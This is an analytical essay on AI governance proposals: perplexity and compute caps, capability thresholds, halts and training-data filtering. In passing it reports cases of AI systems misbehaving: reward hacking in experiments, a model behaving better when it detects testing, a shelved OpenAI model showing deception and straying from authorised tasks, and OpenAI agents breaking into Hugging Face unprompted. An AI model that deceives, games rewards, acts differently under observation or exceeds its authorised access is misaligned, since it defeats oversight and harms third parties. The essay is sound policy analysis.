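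The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing the task, as in the reward hacking experiments. Kaplan also published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that had similar later training. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest.

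The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, which may explain its better behaviour. Lower loss also carries a risk, because models can then do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

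The first objection is enough to reject a cap on perplexity alone. But Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues would add to the proposal to account for later training. They conclude that it would do some good but less than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit such evaluators.

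### Caps on computing power

Governments could instead limit the computing used for training. This would be easier to inspect, since large training runs need large buildings full of chips. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already impose extra safety duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, though neither law bans larger training runs.

Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent progress, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵.

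A lower threshold is harder to police. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would need only 2,900. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user worries that this undermines proposed treaties that depend on monitoring every large cluster, because an unmonitored one might soon be big enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with a third of that.

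A cap on everything a company spends on AI research would be harder to escape than a cap on single training runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he prefers caps on computing power to limits on what a finished model can do. He stresses that any slowdown has to cover research as well as training runs.

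### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies' existing safety policies set capability thresholds, but these rarely forbid an ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes the thresholds as abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping someone with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic could therefore release Fable 5.1 with classifiers as a safeguard, although it had judged that the underlying model could give roughly this kind of help.

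Altman and Brockman's proposal has the same conditional form, but it sets its thresholds by general ability and applies them to every company. Pachocki would also have developers stop at the limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Until they did, the limit would be a true cap on capability, since nobody could build the stronger model. Once a company reached the milestone, the limit would move. The scheme's strictness therefore depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough, which the proposal leaves open.

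Companies also withhold models for reasons other than capability. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour rather than its capability, so inspecting the training data could hardly have led to the same decision.

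Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it. Anthropic's staff already use the company's strongest internal model, which scored 186.3 on its capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training such a model before using it for AI research.

### Slowing down or stopping

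Some people think conditional limits are too weak. Davidmanheim would start by halting all training until companies have agreed on rules, because the risk is so high and so uncertain. A common argument for a halt is that a model's behaviour emerges as training automatically adjusts billions of parameters, so developers can't check and correct it as they could code they had written. Nobody can yet read those parameters well enough to know what a much more capable model would do. Others would support a halt even if that problem were solved, because they fear what people could do with such a model.

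Larsen and colleagues want to slow down now rather than wait for a particular warning sign. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate for AI that improves itself. They also think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite a cap on perplexity.

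Concern about the speed of AI development is common inside the companies too. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that employees asked the US government in July to help build a plan for slowing AI down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

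### Why limit general ability?

The main argument for a cap is that a model can acquire a dangerous skill without dangerous data. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81 per cent of Moonshot's hacking tasks after the company removed security material from its later training. A filter also needs a list of what to remove, and developers cannot list the hazards of an ability they have not foreseen. Pachocki expects surprising abilities to come mainly from general progress in prediction. If so, a cap on that progress would cover dangers that no filter or classifier was designed for.

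Another argument for a cap is that it would limit the damage when harm begins with the model's own conduct. No attacker told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and less capable agents with the same bad tendencies might have tried and failed. But a cap would not improve the conduct itself, and if Kaplan's misalignment scores are a good guide, it could leave developers with slightly worse-behaved models.

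Altman and Brockman add that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Cleaner training data would not address this concern, which is about how far the model's ability exceeds that of the people overseeing it.

### Do exposure limits avoid the objections?

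A cap on general ability would delay benefits along with dangers. In a policy post, OpenAI says more capable AI could bring new medicines, stronger infrastructure and progress on old scientific problems. Exposure limits sacrifice fewer of these benefits because they can target one subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models became bad at medicine but stayed almost as good at everything else. However, people who work in the restricted subject bear most of the loss, and a virologist whose questions Fable refuses may be no better off than under a general cap.

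Rivals who don't join are a problem for both kinds of limit. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep approaching today's frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in December, so if the leaders stopped and others continued, open models might catch up by the spring. Anthropic's six-week delay is less than half of that lead. Followers might also slow down if they rely on the leaders' outputs for training. A filter has the same weakness, since one capable open model trained without it would give attackers most of what the other developers had withheld. But a company gives up less by filtering than by stopping, so a reluctant one may be easier to persuade.

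Capability caps and exposure limits are also both hard to measure. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that governance plans gave them. Perplexity avoids some of these tests' faults, since it doesn't reach a maximum score as they do, but it can't show which abilities a model has at a given value. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at any point on OpenAI's graph. Exposure limits have no agreed unit. Their one advantage here is that inspecting a set of documents doesn't change it, whereas a finished model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

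Kaplan's argument about shifting effort into reinforcement learning also applies to filters. A rule that covered only documents would encourage developers to teach models through tasks instead, so an effective rule would also need to cover everything the model practises, including work that looks like ordinary programming.

Larsen and colleagues worry most that, under a perplexity cap, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal the discoveries, or a company could abandon the cap and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile. A filtered model can catch up even faster, because the missing material usually exists elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues restored what their filter had removed from a protein model in less than a day, for under $80.
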